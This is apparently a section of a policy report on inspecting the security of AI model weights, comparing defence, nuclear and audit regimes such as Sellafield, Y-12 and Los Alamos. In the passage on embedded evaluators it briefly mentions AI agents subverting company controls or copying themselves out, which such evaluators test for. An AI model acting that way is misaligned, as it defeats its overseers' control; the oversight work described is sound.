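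In 2019, DCSA set up the National Access Elsewhere Security Oversight Center to oversee facilities with nothing classified on site. It covers about 5,000 facilities, which should free regional inspectors for more complicated sites. In June 2025 it had 11 civil servants and 47 contractors, or one person for every 86 facilities. All 12 focus groups criticised it, citing too few staff, little effect on risk and unhappy companies. The centre's leaders said it could count the alerts it produced but had difficulty measuring whether they improved security.

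DCSA plans to increase the centre's remote reviews from 100 in fiscal year 2025 to between 800 and 1,200 in 2026, with eight people on loan from the regions. Even at 1,200 a year, reviewing all 5,000 facilities would take more than four years. DCSA is giving the centre more work without more staff of its own, and a regulator of AI model weights could easily do the same to the unit that inspects the cloud companies and smaller data centres holding copies.

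A regulator could score the systems inside each company, giving priority to those with many accounts that can copy weights, fast outside connections, or recent changes that no inspector has examined. It would not need a score to choose between companies, because there are so few developers.

### Inspectors who stay on site

The NRC avoids long gaps between inspections at nuclear power stations by posting resident inspectors there permanently. It began a trial in 1974 and had 20 resident inspectors at plants in 1978. It expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident, and by 1981 every operating site had them, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*. A power station has normally had at least two.

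An inspector who sees the same managers every day may start to make excuses for them. The NRC (2022) therefore limits resident inspectors to seven years at one plant, discourages them from joining social activities with its employees, and requires them to disclose existing relationships with staff or contractors. Under an NRC (2026) manual, residents also spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, and a new resident normally overlaps with the outgoing one for about three months. The limit used to be five years. The NRC (1997) staff thought the five-year limit had helped keep inspectors objective, but planned to try seven years because experience at a plant is also valuable.

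Resident inspectors mainly deal with safety. They may notice a propped-open security door on a night tour, but the NRC's baseline security programme has had 11 inspection procedures that specialists in subjects such as physical security and cyber security carry out every one to three years. In February 2026 NRC staff proposed merging eight of these into two, making more use of the residents' flexibility, and inspecting cyber security every three years instead of every two (ANS). Three years may be tolerable at a reactor whose control systems seldom change, but in that time engineers at an AI developer could replace most of what the inspectors had examined.

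A resident inspector at a developer would be most useful for noticing changes. They could read the list of new data centres, accounts and AI agents each week, attend the meetings where engineers plan new ways to access the weights, and call in specialists when something looked wrong. The job would be easier to fill because the inspector would not have to be the most skilled hacker on site.

### The assessors already inside AI companies

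Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit outsiders for longer periods. In October 2026, six METR employees gained employee-level access to Anthropic, where they use company equipment, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

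These terms are much better than those for an earlier METR review of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could have blocked publication. Redactions can still hide a lot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

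OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will investigate for four months whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of unpaid work on the company's own alignment tests, with access that is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides any requests for further access. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

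None of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to find out whether a spy could steal the weights. Apollo's work comes closest because it covers AI agents subverting the company's controls, which would include an agent trying to copy itself out of the company. It doesn't cover an engineer copying the weights onto a storage drive. METR's remit at Anthropic is broader. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that embedded evaluators should report incidents and verify "safety practices and commitments", which could include promises about weight security. But Anthropic asks for evaluators who are experts in assessing what models can do, and six people with that expertise may not know how to break into a data centre.

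### How many inspectors weights would need

No agency has inspected weight security, so any staffing estimate depends on assumptions. Suppose a law covers eight developers and each inspector has 40 working weeks a year after leave and training.

| Work | Assumption for each developer, each year | Total for eight developers |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Two, full-time | 16 people |
| Full inspection | Six specialists for eight weeks, including preparation and writing | 384 person-weeks |
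| Mock thefts | Four, each taking four testers three weeks | 384 person-weeks |
| Data centre visits | Five sites, each taking two people two weeks | 160 person-weeks |
| Checks on corrections and major changes | 20 person-weeks | 160 person-weeks |

The visits would take 1,088 person-weeks, which requires 28 inspectors. With the 16 residents, that makes 44 inspectors. If every two inspectors need one other employee, such as a lawyer, a threat analyst or someone to protect the inspectorate's computers, the total staff is 66. At $400,000 each for pay, equipment and travel, they would cost about $26 million a year, roughly a sixth of what DCSA spent on industrial security in 2025.

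The size of the inspectorate depends most on the number of developers. With 15 developers, it would need about 120 people. Monthly mock thefts at eight developers would raise the staff needed from 66 to about 95, although AI agents could probably do much of the attacking.

A developer would get far more attention than a defence contractor, and more than a nuclear reactor. DCSA has one field employee for every 38 facilities, while this inspectorate would have more than five inspectors for every developer. A typical reactor has received about 2,018 hours of direct inspection a year under the NRC's main oversight programme, according to ANS. The estimate for a developer is about 8,600 hours, including preparation. The difference seems justified while developers keep rebuilding their systems and inspectors are still learning what to look for. If testers fail to steal the weights in several rounds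 of mock thefts, the regulator could reduce inspections.

### Recruitment, pay and capture

Finding 44 good inspectors would be harder than paying for them. The US government's general pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and a leading developer can offer a skilled security engineer several times that, including shares. Congress already lets bank regulators set their own pay, and could do the same here. It could also charge developers a compulsory fee, as it does nuclear operators through the NRC. Developers should have no say in the amount, because a company that negotiates its inspector's budget can push for a smaller one after a bad report.

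Higher pay would still not match the developers' offers, so the inspectorate should also borrow specialists from the national laboratories and the National Security Agency for a year or two. New recruits will need time to learn the work, so a regulator of weights should start hiring at least a year before its first full inspection. DCSA, for example, opened an academy in October 2024 where new inspectors take classes and then train in the field.

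Capture, in which inspectors come to serve the interests of the companies they inspect, is a serious danger in such a small industry. Even before the six evaluators arrived, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and too many personal ties to Anthropic, and that the company could withdraw any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Disclosing these ties helps readers judge METR's reports, but evaluators whose friends work at the company still face pressure.

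A law would prevent developers from withdrawing inspectors' access. Inspectors could still befriend a developer's staff or hope to work there, so the regulator should copy the NRC's rules on relationships and move resident inspectors after about three years instead of seven. Knowledge of one company's network goes out of date faster than knowledge of a reactor, so shorter postings would sacrifice less useful experience than they would at a nuclear plant. A one-year ban on former inspectors joining a developer would also help, but the government should pay them during that year, or few engineers will become inspectors.

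The inspectorate would be an attractive target because its files would describe every developer's weaknesses. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March. It also reported that in May other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. The inspectorate should store its detailed findings about each developer at that developer's premises, so that a single break-in at its offices could not expose all of them.

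## Correction, penalties and disclosure after an inspection

An inspectorate's file on a developer's weaknesses is far less useful to a thief once the developer has corrected them. DCSA sets contractors deadlines for corrections and can take away the clearance of a company that will not make them. ONR can take an operator to court. But both agencies usually work too slowly to protect model weights, and a developer whose customers are mostly private can do without a clearance.

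### Deadlines after a DCSA review

If DCSA rates a facility satisfactory or better, it follows up in writing to ask how the contractor has dealt with each fault. According to GAO, the time limits are 15 days for vulnerabilities and 30 days for administrative findings. After a lower rating, officials also carry out a compliance review, which they should complete within 120 days of a marginal rating or 30 days of an unsatisfactory one.

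About 99 per cent of facilities pass, so DCSA judges most corrections from correspondence. This is adequate when the company can send proof, such as a list of closed accounts. It works less well when the fault was a bad habit. A company can truthfully write that staff now check the computer logs every week, but they may have stopped by the time a reviewer returns two or three years later.

By September 2025, DCSA and the contractors had closed 576 of the 815 security violations that were open at some point in the fiscal year, or 71 per cent. Closing one took 67 days on average. The other 239 had already been open for an average of 101 days. GAO also shows how long the 1,032 open vulnerabilities had lasted since the review that found them:

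| Time since the review | Vulnerabilities still open | Share of all 1,032 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 days | 722 | 70% |
| More than 60 days | 394 | 38% |
| More than 90 days | 225 | 22% |
| 200 days or more | 53 | 5% |

Of the vulnerabilities still open, 78 per cent had been open for 90 days or less. This is not the share that contractors correct within 90 days. Leaving out vulnerabilities they had already corrected makes contractors look slower than they are, while including recent ones that may stay open for another year makes them look faster. One vulnerability had been open for more than 1,000 days, but the figures do not show whether it was as minor as a missed briefing or as serious as a way into a classified network.

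The delay before a review matters more than the time contractors take to correct faults afterward. At DCSA's recent pace, a fault that only a review would reveal goes unnoticed for about 16 months. If contractors corrected faults twice as fast, each fault would last only a few weeks less.

For model weights, even 15 days is too long. A thief copying a two-terabyte model at one megabyte per second would have almost two thirds of it by then, and could finish on the first day with a faster connection. If inspectors find a route that lets one person copy a whole model, the developer should close it before the inspectors leave and explain the fault in writing afterwards. The inspectors should try the route again once it is closed. DCSA's deadlines would be reasonable for lesser faults, such as overdue training.

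### Invalidating or revoking a clearance

DCSA can invalidate a facility clearance if a company's failure to follow the rules affects its ability to protect classified information. The company then cannot receive new classified contracts or material, but it has a chance to correct the faults. DCSA can revoke the clearance if the company refuses to correct them, cannot correct them, or has consistently failed to protect classified information.

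Invalidation is a more practical threat than revocation. If a manufacturer with three classified contracts is bidding for a fourth, invalidation could keep it from winning the fourth, which would probably go to a competitor. The armed forces would still receive what they had ordered under the other three. Revocation would end all the manufacturer's classified work, so officials may hesitate to use it against the only company that makes a part they need.

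### How ONR increases the pressure

ONR has several steps between advice and prosecution. Inspectors can record a fault as a regulatory issue, rated from level 1 (the most serious) to 4, and track it until the operator resolves it. They can also send an enforcement letter that requires improvements. A site report by ONR (2026) describes four inspections at Sellafield's nuclear material facilities between January 2023 and January 2026 that found inadequate maintenance. ONR sent an enforcement letter about both the latest fault and the trend, and opened a level 3 issue.

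If letters are not enough, an inspector can serve an improvement notice, which gives the operator a legal deadline to correct a breach. A prohibition notice can stop an activity that risks serious injury. The injury test would not suit model weights, because copying a file does not immediately injure anyone. A law on weights would need a notice that lets an inspector close a route to the file immediately.

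ONR can also raise a site's attention level. Enhanced and significantly enhanced attention bring more inspections and meetings, and usually a plan for returning to routine attention. ONR recovers its costs from the industry, so closer attention can cost an operator money. ONR says a site can move to a better level only after sustained improvement over a long period.

### The Sellafield case

Sellafield, in north-west England, holds the world's largest stockpile of plutonium. Its state-owned operator, Sellafield Ltd, had a security plan that ONR had approved, and between 2019 and 2023 it did not follow the parts on computer security. ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* lists the three offences to which the company pleaded guilty in June 2024:

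- By March 2021 it had not arranged the required yearly checks of its operational technology, the computers that control equipment, by an authorised tester.
- By March 2022 it had not arranged the same checks of its ordinary IT systems.
- By March 2023 it had not adequately protected sensitive nuclear information on its IT network.

Sellafield had told ONR that the yearly checks were done (Martin, *Sellafield, UK's largest nuclear site, fined £330,000 for cybersecurity failings*). The court heard that 75 per cent of the company's servers were vulnerable to attack (Isaac and Lawson, 2024, *Sellafield 'sorry' as it admits guilt for failures*).

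The company had plenty of warning. ONR intervened repeatedly and moved Sellafield to significantly enhanced attention for cyber security in 2021/22, but the last offence continued into 2023. That year an inspector noted that recovering from a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, could take up to 18 months. The company's staff had observed that a malicious insider or a successful phishing email could cause the loss of important data.

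Sellafield's lawyers said in court that the company had security systems but that these "were not sufficiently adhered to for a period", according to Computer Weekly. The prosecutor answered that the breaches were not merely "technical", as IENE's *UK Nuclear Waste Site Failed to Heed Warnings Over Cyber Risks* (2024) reports. Both descriptions could be accurate, since failing to follow sound security procedures can leave a site poorly protected.

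On 2 October 2024, Judge Paul Goldspring fined the company £332,500 and ordered it to pay £53,253 in costs. He called the failings serious and placed them at the high end of medium culpability, but noted no evidence of harm. He attributed them to industry-wide difficulty in recruiting qualified staff. That may explain why nobody arranged the checks, but not why the company told ONR that they were done. The case was ONR's first prosecution under the 2003 security regulations.

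The *Guardian* had reported that hackers linked to Russia and China had broken into Sellafield's systems. The company and the government denied it, and ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the failings. However, the company had neglected its computer security for years, so it would have had difficulty noticing a careful intruder.

An inspector of model weights should ask for test reports directly from the testers, because a developer could give the same false assurance. The charges also show the value of specific promises in a security plan. ONR needed little more than the plan and the absence of a tester's report to prove that Sellafield had missed a yearly check. Proving that protection was not "adequate" would take much more argument if a company contested it.

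### Sellafield since the fine

The chief executive, Euan Hutton, told the court he believed the problems were "in the past" (Dalton, 2024, *Sellafield / Operator Ordered To Pay Nearly £400,000 Over Cybersecurity Failings*). But ONR kept the company under significantly enhanced attention for another 13 months. It lowered the level to enhanced in November 2025, crediting extra resources, better governance and a new chief information security officer.

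ONR had already seen a year of improvement when the judge imposed the fine, so the fine did not start this recovery. The prospect of prosecution may have helped, but new managers might have made the same changes without it.

Sellafield is still under enhanced attention for cyber security. Even if it achieves the outcomes ONR has set, it may not return to routine attention until about the end of 2027, some eight years after the failings began. Its physical security returned to routine attention in November 2024, after what ONR called a demanding demonstration exercise. But inspectors can still find problems at a site under routine attention. In March 2026 they examined how well Sellafield's emergency and security systems, including cameras and access controls, would cope with a power cut. They found significant weaknesses, such as unclear ownership of critical equipment, and ONR has been considering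 what enforcement to use.

Other operators have similar problems with cyber security. ONR said in its annual report of October 2026 that cyber security across the industry was still below the expected level, especially in governance, staffing and leadership, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026).

Chatham House, a London research institute, cited Sellafield when it warned that nuclear licensing often tolerates "long periods of risky working practices" (CND Salisbury, *The nuclear industry is weak on cyber security*). ONR has described its approach to cyber problems at the electricity company EDF as balancing accountability with "allowing space for improvements". Some patience is reasonable, because replacing old computer systems takes years and ONR cannot sensibly shut Sellafield, where the plutonium and waste would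 still need guards.

That reason does not apply to weights, because a developer can delete a badly protected copy or disconnect it from the network within hours. A regulator therefore does not need to tolerate a dangerous fault while the developer works on a permanent solution.

### Why the fine was small

Sellafield spends more than £2.5 billion a year, so the fine equalled roughly an hour of its spending. Courts have fined the company more for other offences. ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined after worker scaffolding ladder fall* (2023) reports a fine of £400,000, and Mondaq describes a £700,000 fine, upheld by the Court of Appeal, for failing to separate radioactive waste from ordinary waste properly.

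Part of the difference comes from who would pay the fine. Goldspring took into account the guilty plea, and also the company's public funding, because a larger fine would have taken money from cleaning up the site. When the waste offences happened, a private consortium was running Sellafield for profit. A commercial AI developer could not ask for leniency on the ground that taxpayers would pay its fine.

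Evidence of harm probably mattered too. The fall from the ladder seriously injured a worker's back, while nobody had shown that the computer failings hurt anyone. Harm would often be hard to prove with weights as well, because a spy who copies them may leave no trace. A law should therefore base penalties on how easily someone could have taken the weights and how long the developer knew about the fault, without requiring proof of a theft.

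### Sanctions for a developer that needs no clearance

Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, almost all of it from businesses and the public. If it lost a facility clearance, it would lose some defence work. A fine as large as Sellafield's, about $435,000, would equal about 11 minutes of revenue. Even the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $600 million, or 11 days of revenue, and regulators seldom impose the maximum. If correcting a fault would delay an important model by a month, the developer might prefer to pay the fine.

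A fine that grows daily until the developer corrects the fault would work better than a single payment, because it would make delay expensive. But the strongest ordinary sanction would probably be a version of invalidation, in which the developer could not train or release a more capable model until it had corrected the fault. Developers compete mainly through new models, so a freeze of a few weeks could matter more to them than a large fine. The developer could keep serving its existing models, so customers, who did nothing wrong, would not lose service.

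The US export order of June 2026 showed that restricting models can make a developer respond quickly, since Anthropic and the government settled the matter in less than three weeks. But the order also cut off existing customers, which is a reason to prefer a freeze on new models.

A freeze alone would leave the existing weights exposed, so inspectors also need the power to close a route or take a copy offline. The regulator could use its powers in this order:

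| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| One person or AI agent could copy a whole model | The developer closes the route or takes the copy offline the same day |
| A serious fault remains after its deadline | A fine for each further day |
| The fault remains 30 days after the deadline, or the developer lied about correcting it | No training or release of more capable models until inspectors have tested the correction |
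| The developer repeatedly refuses to comply | A court order to move the weights to a site that meets the standard, or to delete the exposed copies |

A freeze could help a foreign competitor, and a regulator might not dare to impose one on a developer whose models the armed forces depend on. Officials could also use a freeze to punish a company for unrelated reasons. Setting the conditions in advance and giving the developer a court hearing within days would reduce these risks. The smaller sanctions are also necessary, because a regulator whose only sanction is a freeze may excuse a serious fault to avoid imposing one.

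### Who can see the results

| Inspection | What the public can usually see | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| DCSA review | National totals, mostly through GAO | Each facility's rating and faults |
| ONR inspection | Attention levels, and summaries and ratings of some inspections | Security plans and details of weaknesses |
| NRC security inspection | National totals, and the cover letters of inspection reports | The description of each security finding |
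| IPPAS mission | That it took place and who led it | The report, unless the government publishes it |

DCSA tells each contractor its rating and can warn the government agencies whose contracts are at risk, but it does not publish a list of ratings. Its officials told GAO that they produce no annual report on trends, although they brief industry on common faults. DCSA publicly names the winners of its yearly Cogswell awards for excellent security, but not the facilities with the worst security.

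ONR is more open. It published its amber rating for computer security at Heysham 1, a nuclear power station, after inspecting the station's ageing IT systems (ONR, 2025). It also published a summary of an inspection at Sellafield that checked emergency arrangements against one section of the site's security plan (ONR, 2026). The inspectors interviewed staff, sampled records and visited access control points, and found nothing significant that needed immediate attention. The summary describes what they examined without revealing how to get past it. ONR's inspectors also usually attend meetings of a local group near Sellafield, where they answer questions about their site reports.

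This openness has limits. The BBC's *Watchdog drops extra Sellafield security checks* reports that when ONR ended its extra scrutiny of Sellafield's physical security, it said it could not reveal the cause. ONR has also examined cyber security leadership at 11 operators, but it plans to share the combined findings with industry and government, not the public. It also withholds the annexes to its security principles, so outsiders can see that a site is rated amber but not exactly which standard it missed.

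### What outside auditors add

The public also needs to know whether inspectors are competent, which a facility's rating doesn't show. GAO could examine this at DCSA because it obtained the agency's internal figures and interviewed 80 of the agency's field staff in groups. It published the backlog, the shortage of inspectors and the complaints about the remote oversight centre without naming any vulnerable contractor. The Department of Energy's inspector general likewise disclosed the leak of the exercise at Y-12, which the site's successful result would otherwise have hidden.

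Auditors invited by a company have less freedom. When Anthropic redacted one of METR's reports, readers learned from METR that evidence was missing, but they could not judge whether removing it was justified.

Congress could give GAO the right to read everything an inspectorate for AI model weights finds, and to have independent testers repeat a sample of the inspectorate's mock thefts. GAO would be too slow to deal with individual faults, since its audit of DCSA took 18 months. It would instead check whether the inspectors were missing faults or treating developers too leniently.

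### How much to publish

There are clearly good reasons to keep some findings secret. If a report identifies an unmonitored connection between a developer's training network and the internet, a thief could use that information until somebody closes the connection. Even a bad rating could show a foreign intelligence service which developer to attack first. With only about eight developers, the regulator could not hide a weak one by publishing a national average.

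But secrecy also protects a developer from embarrassment and an inspectorate from questions about its work, and outsiders can't tell which purpose it is serving. For years ONR publicly reported serious cyber security problems at Sellafield, which holds far more plutonium than any terrorist could use. It evidently judged that this general warning would help the public more than it would help an attacker. Customers, investors and members of Congress can't probe a developer's defences for themselves, as a capable intelligence service can.

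The regulator of weights should therefore publish each developer's rating, the date of its last inspection, the number of serious faults and the age of the oldest one still open. If an open fault could let someone steal a whole model, the regulator should delay publication until the developer has closed that route, which should take days at most. Software researchers similarly give a manufacturer time, often 90 days, to correct a flaw before they describe it publicly. The regulator should usually describe only the type of fault, because the details may reveal how a developer's network is arranged even after the fault is corrected.

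Publication could make developers less willing to report their own mistakes. Contractors report most of the security violations that DCSA records, and they might report fewer if each one lowered a public score. To avoid this, the regulator could count the faults that a developer reports separately from those that inspectors find. A developer that reported nine faults, and where inspectors found one more, would then look better than one that reported none and where inspectors found six.

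## Breaches at sites that had passed inspection

Publishing a developer's rating helps customers only if developers with good ratings are harder to steal from. Two American nuclear weapons sites had serious security failures soon after receiving excellent marks. At a Navy contractor, hackers took submarine data from a network that the inspectors of classified work did not cover.

### The break-in at Y-12

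In 2003, guards at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee saw details of a security exercise before it took place. In 2012 the site planned to spend about $150 million on security. DOE's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, told a U.S. House hearing that Y-12 was "the Fort Knox of the Department". At about 4.20 a.m. on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through a boundary fence and three inner fences with sensors. They reached the outer wall of the building that stores highly enriched uranium, hit it with a hammer and defaced it with spray paint and human blood.

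The sensors set off several alarms, and the guards knew at once. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), one guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another searched with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose, and missed the protesters even though they were in the picture. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance. The first officer to drive to the scene noticed the protesters only when they walked up to his vehicle to surrender.

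Wildlife set off so many false alarms at Y-12 that the guards had stopped taking alarms seriously. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2015) later found that the site's new alarm system had significantly increased the number of false or nuisance alarms. A stationary camera covering the spot where the protesters got in had been broken for about six months. Y-12 had put cameras in a category that allowed slow repairs, while the Pantex weapons plant in Texas treated them as critical. After the break-in, staff repaired one camera within 24 hours, and inspectors said another had only needed someone to flip a switch.

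Contractor and federal managers had known about the broken equipment from a daily list, but nobody worked out what the faults meant together. Federal officials at the site said that under a new oversight policy they could not make the contractor repair equipment if it had a temporary substitute, such as sending a guard to look. Some of these substitutes had become permanent.

The favourable ratings came largely from the companies being rated. Since at least 2010, federal quarterly reports had described Y-12's physical security as working well, but officials based those reports on the contractors' self-assessments. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013), Representative Loretta Sanchez said that the operator also drafted its own performance evaluation. The operator received an excellent rating for security in fiscal year 2011, which contributed to a $51 million incentive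 fee.

DOE's independent inspectors did better but did not prevent the break-in either. In May 2012 they concluded that the alarm system was very likely to detect intruders. They were right, but that review did not cover the guards' response. In 2008 a full inspection, including mock attacks, had found serious problems. The site fixed them and officials confirmed the fixes, but the chief inspector, Glenn Podonsky, told the House that the fixes had deteriorated by 2010 and 2011. This should worry a regulator more than a missed fault would, because the inspectors had found many of the right problems four years before the break-in.

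### The guards' leaked test

DOE sent inspectors back to Y-12 in late August. At about 11 p.m. on 29 August, one of them found a copy of the next day's written test for guards in the patrol car of the officer escorting him. The DOE Office of Inspector General found that the inspectors had emailed the test to the operator for comment, partly because federal officials at many sites did not know enough about guarding to review it. The operator forwarded it to the guard company, where supervisors shared the test and its answers as training material.

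The supervisors denied any intention to cheat, which is hard to believe because one of their emails warned that it "would not be a good idea" for a guard to have the questions in hand during an audit. The inspectors rewrote the test. If one of them had not happened to look in that car, the guards who had failed to stop three people with bolt cutters a month earlier might have earned a good result.

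After the break-in, the government moved the guards under the operator's contract so that one company controlled both people and equipment. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), it then ended the guard company's contract, chose a new operator and introduced unannounced tests. Several senior managers lost their posts. The site had more trouble with new equipment. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* reports that the site spent more than $50 million on its security system but did not integrate its security and access controls as required.

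### The missing hard drives at Los Alamos

The two drives that went missing at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2000 are the closest nuclear parallel to a stolen file of weights. Each was about the size of a pack of cards. They held weapons data for an emergency team that disables nuclear devices, and a thief could have copied them and put them back.

Staff noticed on 7 May that the drives were not in their vault. The rules required them to report this within eight hours, but the laboratory's director did not hear until 1 June. On 16 June the drives turned up behind a photocopier, inside the secure area but outside the vault. *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000), a review that the energy secretary had requested, reports that the drives had been unaccounted for since at least 7 May and possibly since January, but could not establish where they had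 been. A member of Congress said that investigators suspected sloppy handling and a cover-up, not espionage, but finding the drives could not prove that nobody had copied them.

About six months before the drives were reported missing, DOE's independent inspectors rated the laboratory satisfactory, the highest of three grades. In *Prepared Statement of Dr. John C. Browne* (2000), the director told Congress that reviewers had examined the laboratory's security 16 times in 1999. DOE's inspector general alleged that managers had raised the ratings in some of the laboratory's self-assessments. Browne disputed this, saying the laboratory could not validate the findings.

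In the House Commerce Committee's *Weaknesses in Classified Information Security Controls at DOE's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories* (2000), Fred Upton, who chaired the hearing, said that 26 people could enter the vault freely and take the drives without leaving a written record. About half had no need to know what was on the drives. Nobody had changed the combination since 1996, although the list of authorised people had changed. By 1993, Los Alamos had also stopped accounting for each Secret document individually, after the government, to save money, dropped the requirement.

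Upton blamed DOE's rules, which he considered so loose that almost any arrangement would comply. Baker and Hamilton found the rules generally "rigorous and thorough", and if anything too numerous. Both views can be partly right, since the many rules lacked the one that mattered most here, a requirement to record who took a drive containing a large collection of secrets.

A presidential advisory board had already found massive holes in the laboratory's security in June 1999 (Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000)), but Baker and Hamilton concluded that DOE's oversight had not identified the particular shortcomings behind the loss. They also found that staff were less candid with inspectors because they feared prosecution after an earlier spying case.

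Afterwards, Los Alamos began logging everyone who entered its vaults, put barcodes on portable drives that held secret weapons data, and shortened its access lists, cutting the one for the area around the vault from about 1,300 people to 600. These changes did not solve the wider problem. SecurityInfoWatch's *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* says that in a later year the University of California, which ran the laboratory, received only $2.9 million of a possible $8.7 million fee because of major weaknesses in controlling classified material.

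### The submarine data taken in 2018

In January and February 2018, hackers broke into the network of a company working for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Rhode Island. In June, the *Washington Post* reported that they had taken 614 gigabytes of data and that American officials blamed the Chinese government. The stolen data included plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile for submarines, sensor data, and information about cryptographic systems in submarine radio rooms.

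All of this was on the company's unclassified network, though officials acknowledged that the material could count as classified when combined. The Navy did not name the company, so the public cannot look up how inspectors had rated it. Even the best rating would have offered little reassurance, because a DCSA reviewer could have found all the safes locked and the classified computers in order while the hackers copied files from the unclassified network.

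Other rules did cover the unclassified network. Contractors had to meet a federal cyber security standard by the end of 2017, only weeks before the theft, but the government mostly relied on their own assurances that they complied. In September 2018 the Navy ordered tougher terms for its most important contracts, including encryption of stored data and government review of security plans. In 2019 auditors exposed the weakness of relying on contractors' assurances, and a Navy review described the service and its suppliers as under "cyber siege".

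### What inspectors of weights should check

These breaches had several causes in common, and each suggests something to look for at an AI developer.

The people checking the defences often established that a measure was in place, but not that it would stop anyone. When Y-12's staff tested security equipment, they checked only that it was sending a signal, so they missed a broken feature that would probably have revealed the protesters before they reached the building. At an AI developer, a dashboard may show that the monitoring software is running even though an engineer has switched off the rule that detects bulk copying. An inspector should trigger that rule and follow the alert until someone cuts the connection, and should count the test as failed if nobody acts on the alert.

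Faults can also last so long that people stop seeing them as faults. Inspectors should ask for a list of every broken monitor, muted alert and temporary exception on the systems that hold weights, showing how old each one is and which manager approved it. They should consider the list as a whole, which nobody did at Y-12. Temporary exceptions should expire after a week unless a manager renews them in writing. The number of alerts also matters. If three analysts receive 600 alerts in an eight-hour shift, they have less than two and a half minutes for each and will probably start dismissing real ones.

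Inspectors also need to recheck faults that have been recorded as fixed. The corrections at Y-12 weakened within about two years, and AI developers change their systems much faster than that. An inspector could retest a sample of corrections without notice after three months.

Divided responsibility made these problems harder to fix. At Y-12, one company maintained the cameras and another employed the guards who depended on them. At Los Alamos, some DOE officials thought the laboratory was responsible for the emergency team's security, while the laboratory's managers thought DOE was. The University of California was responsible under its contract, but a former chairman of its advisory committee on the laboratories did not know this.

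A developer may keep weights on a cloud provider's machines in a building that belongs to a third company. The inspector should ask each company separately who would disconnect a server at three in the morning if someone were copying a model. If the developer expects the provider to act and the provider is waiting for the developer's instructions, the thief may have time to finish. A drill would show whether the agreed plan works. The law should let inspectors visit the cloud provider as well as the developer.

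The Navy's data was outside the inspected boundary. A developer could create the same problem by building a secure network for its finished model while researchers keep a compressed copy on an ordinary cluster. Inspectors who start with the network the developer shows them might miss that copy, along with cloud backups and any copies lent to outside testers. They would find these by following the model through its whole life. Inspectors should also ask what a thief could assemble from less protected systems. An encrypted backup and a program elsewhere that can request its decryption may each look harmless, but a thief could use them together to get the model.

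### Whether good ratings predict good security

Inspectors can fairly object that these cases cannot show how often well-rated sites fail. The public knows about Y-12 and Los Alamos, like Snowden, Martin and Sellafield, because something went wrong. Prevented thefts do not make news, and nobody knows how many spies gave up on a site because its defences were good. The Y-12 protesters were also still outside a fortified building, and DOE said that many more layers of defence protected the uranium.

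When almost every site passes, most breaches will be at sites that passed, even if the ratings are informative. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 sites pass and 10 fail, and that thieves break into 10 of the sites that passed and 2 of those that failed. Sites that passed then account for 10 of the 12 breaches (83 per cent), but a site that failed was about 20 times as likely to be breached. A list of breaches at well-rated sites is therefore little evidence about the value of the ratings unless the reader also knows how many sites had no breaches.

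But successful thefts can go undetected too. The protesters at Y-12 wanted to be found, and the drives at Los Alamos were physical objects whose absence someone could notice. A spy who copies a file tries to stay hidden and leaves the original in place. The known breaches may therefore make inspections look either worse or better than they are.

Experiments in other fields give better evidence that inspections can change behaviour. In a 2012 paper in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 California workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for safety inspections with 409 similar workplaces that it had not chosen. The inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. However, preventing theft differs from preventing accidents because a thief looks for any weakness that an inspector missed.

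Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. In a separate experiment, the researchers had the regulator inspect some factories about twice as often, which had little effect on pollution. Both results suggest that a regulator of model weights should make sure its inspectors are independent and accurate before paying for more visits. Y-12's operator, which drafted its own evaluation, had more influence over its rating than the Gujarat factories had over theirs.

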